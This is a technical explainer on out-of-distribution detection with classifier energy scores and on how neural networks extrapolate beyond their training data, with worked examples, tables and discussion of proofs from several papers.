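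JEM is also hard to train. Training regularly diverged, and Grathwohl and colleagues had to restart it with lower learning rates or stronger regularisation. In *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023), Sustek, Sadhu and colleagues found that the sampled images often have energies far from those of the training images. They suspect that training diverges because the two groups therefore contribute very unequally to the gradient. Nothing limits the unnormalised density, whereas softmax outputs stay between 0 and 1. Balancing the two contributions let them train a JEM on speech, where the original procedure had failed. *JEM++* (2021) is an attempt to improve JEM's accuracy, stability and speed while keeping its objective. Researchers still use these models, for example in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026).

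### The energy score of a plain classifier

Liu and colleagues skip the density training. They take any trained classifier and compute

E(x) = −T log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)/T),

where T is a temperature. Setting T = 1 gives the same formula as JEM's, and higher temperatures made detection worse in their tests. This makes sense, because at a very high temperature the score depends only on the average of the logits, which says little about whether any one class fits the image.

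The standard baseline is softmax confidence, the probability of the most likely class. If m(x) is the largest logit and T = 1, then

log(confidence) = log [exp(m(x)) / Σₖ exp(fₖ(x))] = m(x) + E(x),

and therefore −E(x) = m(x) − log(confidence).

Softmax confidence depends only on how far the top logit is ahead of the others, while the energy also depends on how high the top logit is. Liu and colleagues compare one CIFAR-10 image with one SVHN image. A CIFAR-10 classifier gives them confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies differ much more clearly, at −11.19 and −7.11. The energy is the logarithm of the confidence minus the top logit. Both logarithms are almost zero here, so nearly all of the difference in energy comes from the top logits, which must be about 11.2 and 7.1.

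Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on six foreign datasets. The energy score reduced the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01% but only raised the average AUROC from 90.90% to 91.88%. The largest relative drop in FPR95 was on cropped photographs of scenes, from 30.8% to 8.3%. On photographs of textures, FPR95 fell from 59.3% to 52.8%, but AUROC also fell, from 88.5% to 85.2%. When the classifier was trained on CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 fell from 80.4% to 73.6%, so the detector still accepted almost three quarters of the foreign images.

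### Training to classify does not determine a density

Liu and colleagues explain these gains by saying that the energy, unlike softmax confidence, is "provably aligned with the density of inputs". Xu and Yang (2026) repeat this claim in *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* as a reason for choosing the energy score.

For a network trained only to classify, the claim is wrong. Adding any function c(x) to all K logits changes neither the class probabilities nor the classification loss, because the factor exp(c(x)) cancels in the softmax. But the energy changes by −c(x). Sustek and colleagues describe this freedom and point out that ordinary classifier training does not optimise p(x). Setting c(x) = E(x), for example, makes the energy zero for every input without changing any prediction.

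Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, show that the energy can fail to follow the density even when the class probabilities are exactly right. (Li is also one of the authors of the energy-score paper.) Their one-dimensional illustration has two equally common classes, which follow Gaussians with variance 1 centred at −2 and 2. Two sets of logits both give the correct probabilities:

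- Logits A: −(x + 2)²/2 and −(x − 2)²/2
- Logits B: −2x − 2 and 2x − 2

Logits B are logits A plus c(x) = x²/2. The resulting energies are very different:

| x | True density | Energy from logits A | Energy from logits B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.054 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.00 | −2.00 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 2.00 | −6.00 |
| 6 | 0.00007 | 8.00 | −10.00 |

With logits A, the energy is the negative log-density plus a constant. With logits B, the energy falls steadily as x moves away from the centre, so a detector would accept x = 6 more readily than x = 2, even though the data are about 3,000 times as dense at x = 2. Logits B are an ordinary choice because they are linear in x, just as the last layer of a neural network is linear in the features it receives.

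Liu and colleagues argue for the alignment by noting that training on the classification loss pushes down the energy of the training data. It usually does, but only as a side effect. The loss on an image of class y is −f_y(x) − E(x), so lowering the energy on its own would increase the loss. The gradient pushes the correct class's logit up and the other logits down by the same total amount. The energy is the negative log-sum-exp of the logits and depends mostly on the largest one, so it tends to fall on images that the network already classifies correctly. An EBM uses negative samples to compare the energy of training images with that of other inputs, but the classification loss makes no such comparison.

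JEM offers a rough test of whether the energy score works because it follows the density. If it does, JEM's energy should be the better detector, because JEM is trained to fit p(x). But its AUROC on SVHN is 0.67, compared with 0.91 for the plain classifier's energy. This is not decisive, since short sampling chains may have spoiled JEM's density, but it makes density an unlikely explanation for the plain classifier's results.

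### Why the score can work anyway

A more plausible explanation is that foreign images often have a low top logit. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features in the network's last hidden layer. Training teaches the network features that help it tell its classes apart, such as those that respond to wheels, fur or wings. A foreign image will often trigger these features only weakly, which leaves all the logits low and the energy high. Softmax confidence can still be high, because one low logit can be far ahead of the others.

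Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) provide some evidence for this in *Open-Set Recognition*, which studies whether classifiers can detect classes missing from their training data. Across the standard small benchmarks, the correlation between a classifier's accuracy on its own classes and its AUROC on new ones was 0.95. Across many architectures on ImageNet, it was 0.88 for new classes similar to the training classes and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. The small-scale tests used softmax confidence and two versions of another method, so they are better evidence for the importance of good features than for the energy formula itself. But Vaze and colleagues also recommend replacing softmax confidence with the largest logit.

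If this explanation is right, the score should fail on foreign images that trigger the features strongly. Xu and Yang found that a small number of weights often dominate a classifier's logits, and that foreign images can trigger them. During training, their method caps how much any single weight can contribute to a logit, and it does not fit a density. With this cap, the average AUROC of the energy score for a CIFAR-10 classifier rose from 87.6% to 91.6% on near-OOD data and from 91.2% to 94.6% on far-OOD data.

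Morteza and Li instead tried to make the energy a real log-density of features rather than images. They fitted a Gaussian to the features of each class and replaced the logits with distances to the class means. On CIFAR-100 this reduced the average FPR95 from 73.6% to 57.0%. On CIFAR-10 it raised FPR95 from 33.0% to 37.2% but improved AUROC from 91.9% to 93.2%. An older score that uses only the distance to the nearest class mean got almost exactly the same results, so the benefit seems to come from measuring distance in feature space, with very little from summing over the classes to get a proper density.

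All of these scores depend on features that the network learned for telling known classes apart. A more basic objection to classifier-based detection is that these features may not separate known classes from unknown ones.

### Fine-tuning with example outliers

Because the classification loss leaves c(x) free, a second loss can change the energy without disturbing the predictions. Liu and colleagues use this freedom to train the detector on example outliers. Their starting point was outlier exposure, an earlier method that trains the classifier to give all classes equal probability on a set of outliers. They keep the outliers but add this term to the classification loss, with a weight of 0.1:

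(average over the data of max(0, E(x) − m_in)²) + (average over the outliers of max(0, m_out − E(x))²).

The first part of the loss penalises training images with energies above the margin m_in, and the second penalises outliers with energies below m_out. m_in has to be lower than m_out to create a gap.

The paper's main text swaps the candidate values, listing −3, −5 and −7 for m_in and −15 to −27 for m_out. The appendix gives the values that fit the formula, with m_in = −23 and m_out = −5 for CIFAR-10. An independent implementation in pytorch-ood, *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.energy*, applies the two penalties in the same direction as the formula.

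The mistake matters to anyone who copies the numbers. The CIFAR-10 image from before has an energy of −11.19, and the SVHN image has an energy of −7.11. With the appendix's margins, the CIFAR-10 image has a penalty of (−11.19 + 23)² = 139.5. If the SVHN image were one of the training outliers, its penalty would be (−5 + 7.11)² = 4.5, and training would pull the two energies apart. With the margins exchanged, both penalties are zero, so the extra loss has no effect.

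We can also work out what the fine-tuned energy measures. Let p be the density of the data and q the density of the outliers at some input. If the network is flexible enough, the energy that minimises the added term is

E(x) = (p · m_in + q · m_out) / (p + q).

Where the data are three times as dense as the outliers, the energy is (3 × −23 − 5)/4 = −18.5. Fine-tuning therefore determines c(x), but it makes the energy a measure of p/(p + q), the same quantity that a GAN's discriminator estimates. The energy is then as unreliable as the discriminator on inputs that are rare in both distributions.

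Liu and colleagues took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of small pictures collected from the web, and removed those that also appear in CIFAR. Fine-tuning took about six minutes on one GPU. On CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 3.32%, compared with 8.53% for outlier exposure, and the classification error stayed at about 5%. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 47.6%, compared with 58.1% for outlier exposure. Without fine-tuning, the energy score's FPR95 was 33.0% on CIFAR-10 and 73.6% on CIFAR-100, so the improvements are large, but Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once.

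*Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (2023) reran energy fine-tuning and outlier exposure on four out-of-distribution datasets, using weights supplied by each method's developers. For CIFAR-10, energy fine-tuning had the lower FPR95 on all four. For CIFAR-100, its FPR95 was lower on only one (12.6% against 40.4%) and higher on the other three, so the averages were almost equal, at 59.6% and 59.4%. The example outliers clearly help, but the advantage of the energy loss over outlier exposure is less certain.

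### How the score ranks in recent comparisons

Without fine-tuning, the energy score no longer has a clear lead over softmax confidence. Xu and Yang report results from OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for these detectors, averaged over several training runs:

| Training data and test | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, energy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near-OOD | 48.2% | 61.3% | 88.0% | 87.6% |
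| CIFAR-10, far-OOD | 31.7% | 41.7% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 54.8% | 55.6% | 80.3% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 58.7% | 56.6% | 77.8% | 79.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the energy score's 18-point advantage in FPR95 that Liu and colleagues found has become a disadvantage of 10 to 13 points. pytorch-ood's *CIFAR 10* results show a milder version of the same pattern, with the energy score ahead on AUROC (93.1% against 91.4%) and slightly behind on FPR95 (31.1% against 29.9%). The largest logit has an AUROC of 93.05%, close to the energy's 93.11%, as the formula would suggest. Part of the reversal may come from benchmark code that counts OOD as the positive class. The networks and OOD datasets also differ from those used in 2020.

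The energy score's performance also depends on the training run. On far-OOD data for CIFAR-10, its FPR95 has a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs, compared with 1.8 for softmax confidence. Some variation like this is expected because the training loss doesn't determine the score's level, but a handful of runs is too few to establish the cause.

Because the energy's level is undetermined, a cutoff that suits one network may be useless for another. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the energy score to sort unlabelled images into familiar, foreign and uncertain groups, and discards the uncertain ones. It sets both cutoffs at quantiles of the labelled images' energies, because the energies have no fixed range.

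The best detector depends on the network and on how much the data differ from the training data. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on four training datasets. On a convolutional network, the energy score and the largest logit performed best most consistently for near-OOD data. For far-OOD data, the leading scores used the position of an input's features relative to the class means or decision boundaries. On fine-tuned vision transformers, most of the best scores measured the error in reconstructing a new image's features from a few main directions of variation in the training features.

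Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to predict which scores would suit a network from the geometry of its last layer on the training data, without using any out-of-distribution examples. For a new convolutional architecture, the best score on their predicted shortlist had a 55% to 80% smaller gap to the best available score than the strongest single fixed choice had. For vision transformers, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well as the predicted one.

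## What do neural networks predict far from their training data?

A neural network's predictions far from its training data depend on its architecture and on how the input differs from that data. When the input is scaled up, the output of a ReLU network continues in a straight line, while the outputs of networks with bounded units or a normalisation layer level off. When an image differs from the training images in content or quality rather than scale, the outputs of many networks drift towards a constant. The first two patterns have been proved for particular networks, but the third is mostly an observation.

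### Why every ray ends in one affine piece

A ReLU network is made of affine pieces because each unit, max(0, w·x + b), switches between zero and an affine function at a flat boundary. Wherever the same units are on, the network is a single affine function, Vx + a. A network with finitely many units has finitely many on-off patterns, and so finitely many pieces. According to *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020), the same holds for networks with convolutional and residual layers, leaky ReLU units, and max or average pooling. It doesn't hold for transformers, because attention multiplies functions of the input together.

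Now pick a direction v and follow the inputs tv as t grows from zero.

1. Each first-layer unit receives t(w·v) + b. This is a straight line in t, so it changes sign at most once.
2. Beyond the last of these sign changes, every first-layer output is affine in t. Each second-layer unit therefore also receives a straight line, which changes sign at most once more.
3. Repeating this for every layer gives a distance beyond which no unit switches. From there to infinity, the output is one affine function of t.

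The argument gives no hint of where that distance lies. Consider the small network

f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) − 3·max(0, x − 4),

with training data between 0 and 3. Its slope is 1 up to x = 1 and 2 up to x = 4, and then it becomes −1 for good. The output is 7 at x = 4 and only 1 at x = 10. The third unit is off for every training input, so it receives no gradient, and its crease stays wherever the initialisation put it.

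For classifiers, *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) proves that softmax confidence approaches 1 as inputs move farther out in almost every direction. The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network is affine along each direction once the input is far enough out. It requires unbounded inputs, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range.

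### How quickly the slope settles

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved how fast the output becomes linear for one idealised kind of network. Their proof uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), K(x, x′), which is the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at inputs x and x′. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at the other.

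A network is in the NTK regime if it is infinitely wide, starts from random weights with a particular scaling, and learns by gradient descent with infinitesimal steps. Its kernel then stays constant throughout training. With squared loss, the trained network's output, averaged over initialisations, is

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ),

where x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs and the weights α make the function fit the labels. How the network extrapolates is therefore determined by how K behaves when x is far away.

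Theorem 1 covers two-layer ReLU networks in this regime. For any direction v and any h > 0,

[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h → β_v as t → ∞,

and the left side is within ε of β_v once t is of order 1/ε. The final slope β_v depends on the training data and the direction.

The rate comes from counting the units that have yet to switch. If we treat the bias as an extra input fixed at 1, the input tv, where v has length one, becomes the vector (tv, 1). As t grows, this vector turns towards (v, 0), and the angle between them is arctan(1/t). The probability that a random unit is on for one vector and off for the other is this angle divided by π, which is 25% at t = 1, 3.2% at t = 10 and 0.3% at t = 100. The slope can therefore change very little at large t, because few units are left to switch.

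Theorem 1 limits how much the slope can still change at each distance. Counting affine pieces could not give this result, because an infinitely wide network may have infinitely many pieces, and in a finite network the last boundary between pieces may be a thousand times farther out than the data. However, the constant in the theorem's rate also depends on the data and the direction, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the output straightens close to the training region.

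Xu and colleagues tested this on ordinary networks with two or four layers and widths of 64 to 512. They trained the networks on simple non-linear functions, using more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and settings. For each trained network, they chose 5,000 random directions outwards from the edge of the training region. Along each direction, they took about 100 evenly spaced predictions across a distance of ten times the region's range and fitted a straight line to them. According to the main text, R² (the share of variance that the line explains) was always above 0.99, but the appendix more carefully reports that this was true in over 96% of cases. A line fitted to the parabola x² between x = 1 and x = 11 has an R² of about 0.956, so the 0.99 threshold does separate straight from curved, although less sharply than one might expect.

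### When a straight line is the right answer

If the true function is linear, a ReLU network can extrapolate correctly, but only with suitable training data. Theorem 2 of Xu and colleagues shows that a two-layer ReLU network in the NTK regime converges to the true function everywhere as the number of examples grows, provided the training distribution contains a connected region that meets every direction from the origin, such as a cube around the origin. In d dimensions, 2d examples are enough if there is one on each side of the origin along each of d perpendicular axes.

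A one-dimensional example shows why it matters which directions the training data cover. Suppose the true function is y = x, but all the training inputs are positive. Then x and max(0, x) both fit the data perfectly but differ at every negative input. In the experiments, extrapolation errors were much larger when the training inputs had one coordinate fixed at 0.1, or when some coordinates were always positive or always negative. Xu and colleagues compare such training sets to a photo collection in which camels appear only in deserts, so some combinations of features are missing.

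### Fitting x² between −3 and 3

Curved functions fail in a predictable way. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 units on x² over the interval from −3 to 3. Inside the interval, a ReLU network imitates the curve with short straight pieces. Beyond x = 3 it extends the last piece. The slope of x² at 3 is 6, so the prediction is roughly 6x − 9:

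| x | True value x² | Straight continuation 6x − 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | 36 | 27 |
| 30 | 900 | 171 |
| 200 | 40,000 | 1,191 |

The prediction looks acceptable just outside the training interval and becomes useless further out. More training data would improve the fit inside the interval, but the network still couldn't curve outside it.

Many transformers use GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU. A single GELU unit grows linearly on one side and goes to zero on the other, but a network of them can grow on both sides. The network that Rocha and colleagues trained did so because 34 of its 64 units had positive input weights and grew to the right, while the other 30 had negative input weights and grew to the left. It returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200. The true value at both points is 40,000. In a further test across different widths, 14 of 15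 networks grew on both sides. The exception fitted the data poorly, and all its input weights were positive.

The function |x| is a good control because it consists of two affine pieces. Rocha and colleagues note that a ReLU network trained on an interval containing the corner at zero extrapolates it with almost no error. The training data has to include the corner, though. Training on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth gives a network no information about the other forty-seven, even if it has enough units to represent them all.

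Networks of units that square their input can extrapolate x² correctly. Xu and colleagues found that two-layer networks of these units extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer networks did not. Each hidden layer can double the degree of the polynomial, so a four-layer network, which has three hidden layers, can produce a polynomial of degree eight.

### Bounded units and layer normalisation

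A tanh unit outputs a number between −1 and 1, so a network whose last hidden layer consists of tanh units can output at most the sum of its output weights' absolute values, plus the final bias. Far out along a ray, the units saturate and the output levels off. The same is true of sigmoid units, which are shifted and rescaled tanh units. The sigmoid network that Rocha and colleagues trained on x² levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Both levels are above 9, the value it had learned at the edge of the data, because some units kept changing well beyond that edge. The level depends on which units saturate and where, so it has no particular connection to the true function.

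Layer normalisation has a similar effect on ReLU networks. For each input, it subtracts the mean from a layer's outputs and divides them by their standard deviation. If an input is so large that the biases hardly matter, making it ten times larger makes the outputs of a ReLU layer about ten times larger. The division cancels this factor, so later layers receive almost the same numbers as before.

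Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved two contrasting theorems in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*. Both concern infinitely wide, fully connected networks in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, trained to convergence with squared loss. The networks use units, such as ReLU, whose output scales with their input.

- Without layer normalisation, there is a finite training set for which the expected output is unbounded over all possible inputs.
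- With at least one layer normalisation anywhere in the network, the expected output is bounded over all inputs, for every finite training set.

"Expected" means averaged over random initialisations. The first theorem doesn't apply to every dataset. Its proof uses training inputs that all point in broadly similar directions, which Ziomek and colleagues note is unlikely in very high dimensions, where most pairs of inputs are close to perpendicular. The second theorem follows because normalisation keeps the kernel value K(x, x) from exceeding some constant C, whereas it would otherwise grow without limit as x grows.

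For n training examples with labels no larger than M in absolute value, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

|average of f(x) over initialisations| ≤ M · √(Cn/λ).

Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of kernel values between training inputs, which the theorem assumes is positive. The bound printed in the paper instead has M inside the square root and n outside. That version can't be right in general, because doubling every label doubles the network's prediction but multiplies the printed bound by only √2. The conclusion that the output is bounded still holds.

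The bound can be very loose. With 10,000 examples and C/λ = 100, it allows predictions 1,000 times larger than any training label. It also limits only the average over initialisations, so a single trained network could exceed it.

Boundedness is easier to see for one finite network with fixed weights. Layer normalisation puts its output on a sphere of fixed radius, and the later layers are continuous, so the network's final output is bounded unless a skip connection bypasses the normalisation. But the maximum output depends on the weights and can be enormous. Ziomek and colleagues prove that changing the weights can make the output arbitrarily large without worsening the fit to the training data. Their useful bound therefore depends on which of the equally well-fitting weights gradient descent reaches, which is why they needed the NTK.

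They also trained ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 128 units on one-dimensional sine, linear and quadratic data. Networks without layer normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with it quickly flattened out, which is wrong for the linear data. In another test, they trained networks on proteins with small surface areas and predicted a structural property of larger ones. The R² on the larger proteins was 0.50 with layer normalisation and 0.31 without it, although both kinds of network performed almost equally well on small proteins.

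Bounded output alone probably doesn't explain this gain. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, also makes bounded predictions, because a tree predicts the same value for every input beyond its outermost split. Yet XGBoost scored only 0.27 on the larger proteins.

### A quadratic case near the origin

Even in the NTK regime, two-layer ReLU networks can extrapolate quadratically instead of linearly. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found this by reversing the set-up of Xu and colleagues. The training inputs all move infinitely far from the origin in the same direction, and the test input stays near the origin.

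The creases of a randomly initialised network are concentrated around the origin. A unit's crease lies at a distance from the origin equal to the size of its bias, |b|, divided by the length of its weight vector, w, and the initialisation gives both a similar scale. The function can therefore bend near the origin but has few creases far from it.

The kernel that Xu and colleagues derive makes this concrete. With one training point far out on the negative side of a line, the output near the origin is proportional to

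1 − πx + 2x·arctan(x).

For small x this is close to the parabola 1 − πx + 2x², and the next term is −(2/3)x⁴. For large x it flattens to −1, as expected from Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues. In Kim's proof sketch, every derivative above the second vanishes, but in this example the third derivative vanishes and the fourth does not. The case is also unusual in practice, because people normally centre their data near the origin before training.

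### Shifted images and the best constant answer

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions on unfamiliar photographs often move towards the best constant answer instead of growing linearly. The best constant answer is the single output that would minimise the training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, this is a probability of 10% for each class, and for a network trained with squared loss, it is the average label.

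They tested this on eight datasets, using convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text. The shifts included corrupted CIFAR-10 images, sketches of ImageNet classes, blurred faces, and skin photographs from patients in other countries. To measure how different each test set was from the training data, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. They then measured the average distance between the network's predictions and the best constant answer. The more easily the classifier could distinguish a test set from the training data, the closer the network's predictions usually were to the constant.

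Far from the training data, a network's outputs can move towards the best constant prediction even when that constant isn't zero. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for each possible answer: +1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the best constant prediction for each class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. As the researchers added noise to pictures of cars, the predicted rewards for the classes moved towards −3.5, and abstaining more often had the highest predicted reward.

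Kang and colleagues explain the drift by the weakening of an unfamiliar image's features as they pass through the layers. Training leaves each weight matrix with a few strong directions, and the features of training images mostly lie along them. An unfamiliar image's features lie partly outside these directions, so each multiplication leaves a weaker signal than it would for a training image. If each of five layers passed on 60% as much as it does for a familiar image, the final signal would be about 8% as strong. The output then comes mainly from the biases, which don't depend on the input. When they set the features in a late layer to zero, the biases alone produced something close to the best constant answer. The shrinking features also support the earlier explanation of why a classifier's energy score works.

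Kang and colleagues give a partial proof that a deep ReLU network's output collapses on out-of-distribution inputs. It covers networks trained to separate two classes, with inputs of length at most one. In these networks, gradient descent tends to produce weight matrices dominated by a single direction, and the output collapses if an input's features have little component along that direction. Kang and colleagues hypothesise that this is true of most out-of-distribution inputs, and their measurements support the hypothesis.

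Predictions don't always move towards the constant. Adversarial digits, which were altered to fool the network, produced larger features and moved the predictions away from it. When a network estimated age from faces, its predictions moved towards the constant if the images were blurred, but away from it if they contained random black and white pixels. The network predicted higher ages for noisier images, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

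The evidence is also weaker for single inputs than for whole datasets, because each measured distance is an average over a test set. For the text dataset, Kang and colleagues kept only the foreign reviews that the network misclassified. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this choice alone would bring the predictions closer to the constant.

### Scaling an input and shifting it

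These findings fit together once we separate the kinds of distance involved:

| Behaviour | Networks | Kind of distance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One affine piece at the end of each ray | Finite ReLU networks | Input scaled up | Proof |
| Slope settles at rate 1/t | Two-layer ReLU, NTK regime | Input scaled up | Proof, with similar results in ordinary networks |
| Bounded output | Layer normalisation, NTK regime | Any | Proof for the average over initialisations, with similar results in small networks |
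| Approximately quadratic output | Two-layer ReLU, NTK regime | Data far from the origin, test input near it | Proof |
| Drift towards the best constant | Deep image and text networks | Changed content or quality, similar scale | Observation, with a partial proof |

Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference between growth and drift to the networks. Softmax outputs and normalised features are bounded, and the networks that diverge are mostly small, with low-dimensional inputs. These factors explain only part of the difference, because Kang and colleagues saw features shrink in networks without normalisation and predictions drift in networks trained with squared loss, whose outputs have no upper limit.

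A ReLU network can respond weakly to foreign content and still have outputs that grow linearly with the scale of the input. Without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number t multiplies the output by t. Suppose such a network outputs 10 for a typical training image and 0.1 for a foreign image of the same brightness, because the foreign image has little of what the network responds to strongly. Making the foreign image 100 times brighter would raise its output from 0.1 to 10.

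Real images leave little room for scaling because their pixel values are bounded. If a photograph's brightest pixel is at 80% of the maximum, multiplying every pixel by more than 1.25 pushes some pixels out of the valid range. Results about infinite rays are therefore more relevant to unbounded measurements, such as sensor readings or financial data, than to photographs.

### Why the training data cannot settle the question

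No amount of data from inside the training region determines the function outside it. Take any function f that fits the data between −3 and 3, and consider

g(x) = f(x) + c · max(0, |x| − 3)².

The functions f and g are identical between −3 and 3 for every value of c. At x = 6 they differ by 9c, which can be any number. Training loss, cross-validation and held-out tests inside the interval give them the same score.

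Insisting on smoother functions isn't enough to exclude functions like g. Two functions that equal their own power series must agree everywhere if they agree exactly on an interval, but a finite set of noisy measurements can only establish approximate agreement. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sin(x) and the first five terms of its power series, a polynomial of degree nine. Between −π and π, the two differ by at most 0.007, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

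They also prove a limit on how well any statistical test can tell two such functions apart. Let ε be the root-mean-square difference between the functions over the training inputs, σ the standard deviation of the noise and n the number of measurements. Any test's probability of choosing correctly is at most Φ(√n·ε/(2σ)) for at least one of the two functions, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

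For the sine and its polynomial, ε is about 0.0015 if the inputs are spread evenly. With noise of 0.1, the limit on the probability of identifying the right function is 53% for 100 measurements, barely better than chance, and 77% for 10,000. At x = 4, slightly outside the interval, the functions differ by about 0.095, and 25 measurements there would identify the right one 99% of the time. A few examples from outside the training region can therefore be more informative than thousands from inside it, if they lie where the candidate functions differ.

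Without such examples, we can choose between the candidates only by making an assumption. Aguilar and colleagues trained a tanh network on sin(x) between −π and π, with x as its input. Its error was 0.3% inside the interval and 156% between π and 3π, where answering 0 everywhere would have given 100%. The same kind of network with sin x and cos x as inputs had an error of 0.3% in both regions. Its task was easy because one of the inputs was already the answer. But both networks fitted the training interval equally well, so the difference outside it came from the assumption built into the inputs, not from the training fit. If the polynomial had been the true function, the network with sine and cosine inputs would have had an error of almost 100%.

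When assumptions are explicit, we can calculate their consequences. Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026), in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, consider the largest possible ratio of the mean squared error outside the training region to that inside it. If the error could be any function, this ratio is infinite. If the error must be a combination of a fixed set of features, we can compute the ratio without any labels from the unseen region. For example, if the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, the test inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the error is a multiple of xᵏ, the ratio is 2²ᵏ⁺¹ − 1. This is 7 for k = 1, 31 for k = 2 and about two million for k = 10.

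Wei and colleagues trained models on one phase of a physical system, such as a magnet above its critical temperature, and tested them on another. Polynomials and kernel methods recovered the structure of the unseen phase in all five systems. Neural networks did not, even when they fitted the observed phase almost perfectly. However, a neural network had the lowest prediction error in one system, a fluid heated from below. Polynomials had an advantage for the magnet because its energy is a low-degree polynomial in the magnetisation. Wei and colleagues also computed a limit on the error, but it is valid only if the chosen features can represent the error, and data from the observed phase are not enough to confirm this for the unseen phase.

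For probabilities in the far tail of a distribution, statisticians have a milder assumption to offer. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, start from the same point, that regions without data contain no information and any guarantee needs extra assumptions. Extreme value theory assumes that the tail settles into a regular shape. For many common distributions, the chance that a value above a high threshold u also exceeds x is approximately

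(1 + γ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/γ),

where σ now sets the scale and γ determines how heavy the tail is. As γ approaches 0, the formula becomes exp(−(x − u)/σ).

This replaces an arbitrary continuation with two numbers estimated from the largest observations, but the result is sensitive to errors in those estimates. At ten scale units above the threshold, the formula gives 0.000045 for γ = 0 and 0.0041 for γ = 0.2, about 90 times as much. With 100 observations above the threshold, the standard error of γ is about 0.1, so a sample of that size would often be too small to distinguish these two values.

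## What happens to an energy score far from the data?

The energy of a ReLU network becomes linear far enough along any ray tv, E(tv) = a + bt, because the network reduces to a single affine function there. If the slope b is positive, the density exp(−a − bt)/Z shrinks exponentially with distance, as it should. If b is negative, exp(−E) grows without limit, and the farthest inputs are scored as the most in-distribution.

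A negative slope can easily arise by accident. For example, the small network from earlier, f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) − 3·max(0, x − 4), could serve as the energy for data between 0 and 3. It rises from 0 to 5 across the data and reaches 7 at x = 4, where a turn left over from the initialisation makes it fall as 11 − x. A detector that accepts energies up to 5 would correctly flag inputs between 3 and 6 but accept everything beyond 6.

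### When an energy defines a density

Such an energy defines a density on unbounded inputs only if Z is finite, which requires b to be positive in every direction. If b is zero or negative along even one ray, the energy on that ray stays below some fixed level. A ReLU network has a maximum steepness, so the energy also has an upper limit across all points within a distance of 1 from the ray. These points form an infinitely long tube in which exp(−E) stays above some positive number, so Z is infinite. If b is positive in every direction, exp(−E) decays exponentially with distance t, while the amount of space at distance t in d dimensions grows only as tᵈ⁻¹, so Z is finite.

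An energy with an upper limit, like the earlier example that levelled off at 6, also has an infinite Z. This applies to networks that end in tanh units and to networks with layer normalisation, because Ziomek and colleagues showed that layer normalisation bounds a network's outputs. Layer normalisation therefore makes an energy stable far from the data but prevents it from defining a proper density.

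If the energy keeps falling in some direction away from the data, training with the model's own samples can reveal it, because a Langevin chain that starts moving in that direction keeps moving outwards. However, short chains may never reach such a region, and score matching does not detect the problem at all.

### Wrong values and wrong rankings

An energy function can be badly wrong far from the data and still make a good detector. Suppose a network's energy matches that of a standard normal distribution exactly between −3 and 3 and continues along the tangent outside. Leaving out the constant, the true energy is x²/2 and the network's energy beyond 3 is 3x − 4.5. At x = 10 the network gives 25.5 instead of 50, so it overestimates the density by a factor of about 44 billion. But both energies rise steadily with distance from zero, so they rank all inputs the same way. The threshold that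 accepts 95% of the data is 1.92 for both, and the two detectors make identical decisions.

In two dimensions, the network can rank distant points in the wrong order without harming detection. If a point's energy is the sum of one such energy for each coordinate, the true energies of (10, 0) and (7, 7) are 50 and 49, but the network's are 25.5 and 33, which reverses their order. Both are still far above the energies of the data. FPR95 and AUROC only compare out-of-distribution inputs with in-distribution ones, so mistakes in ranking out-of-distribution inputs among themselves don't affect either metric.

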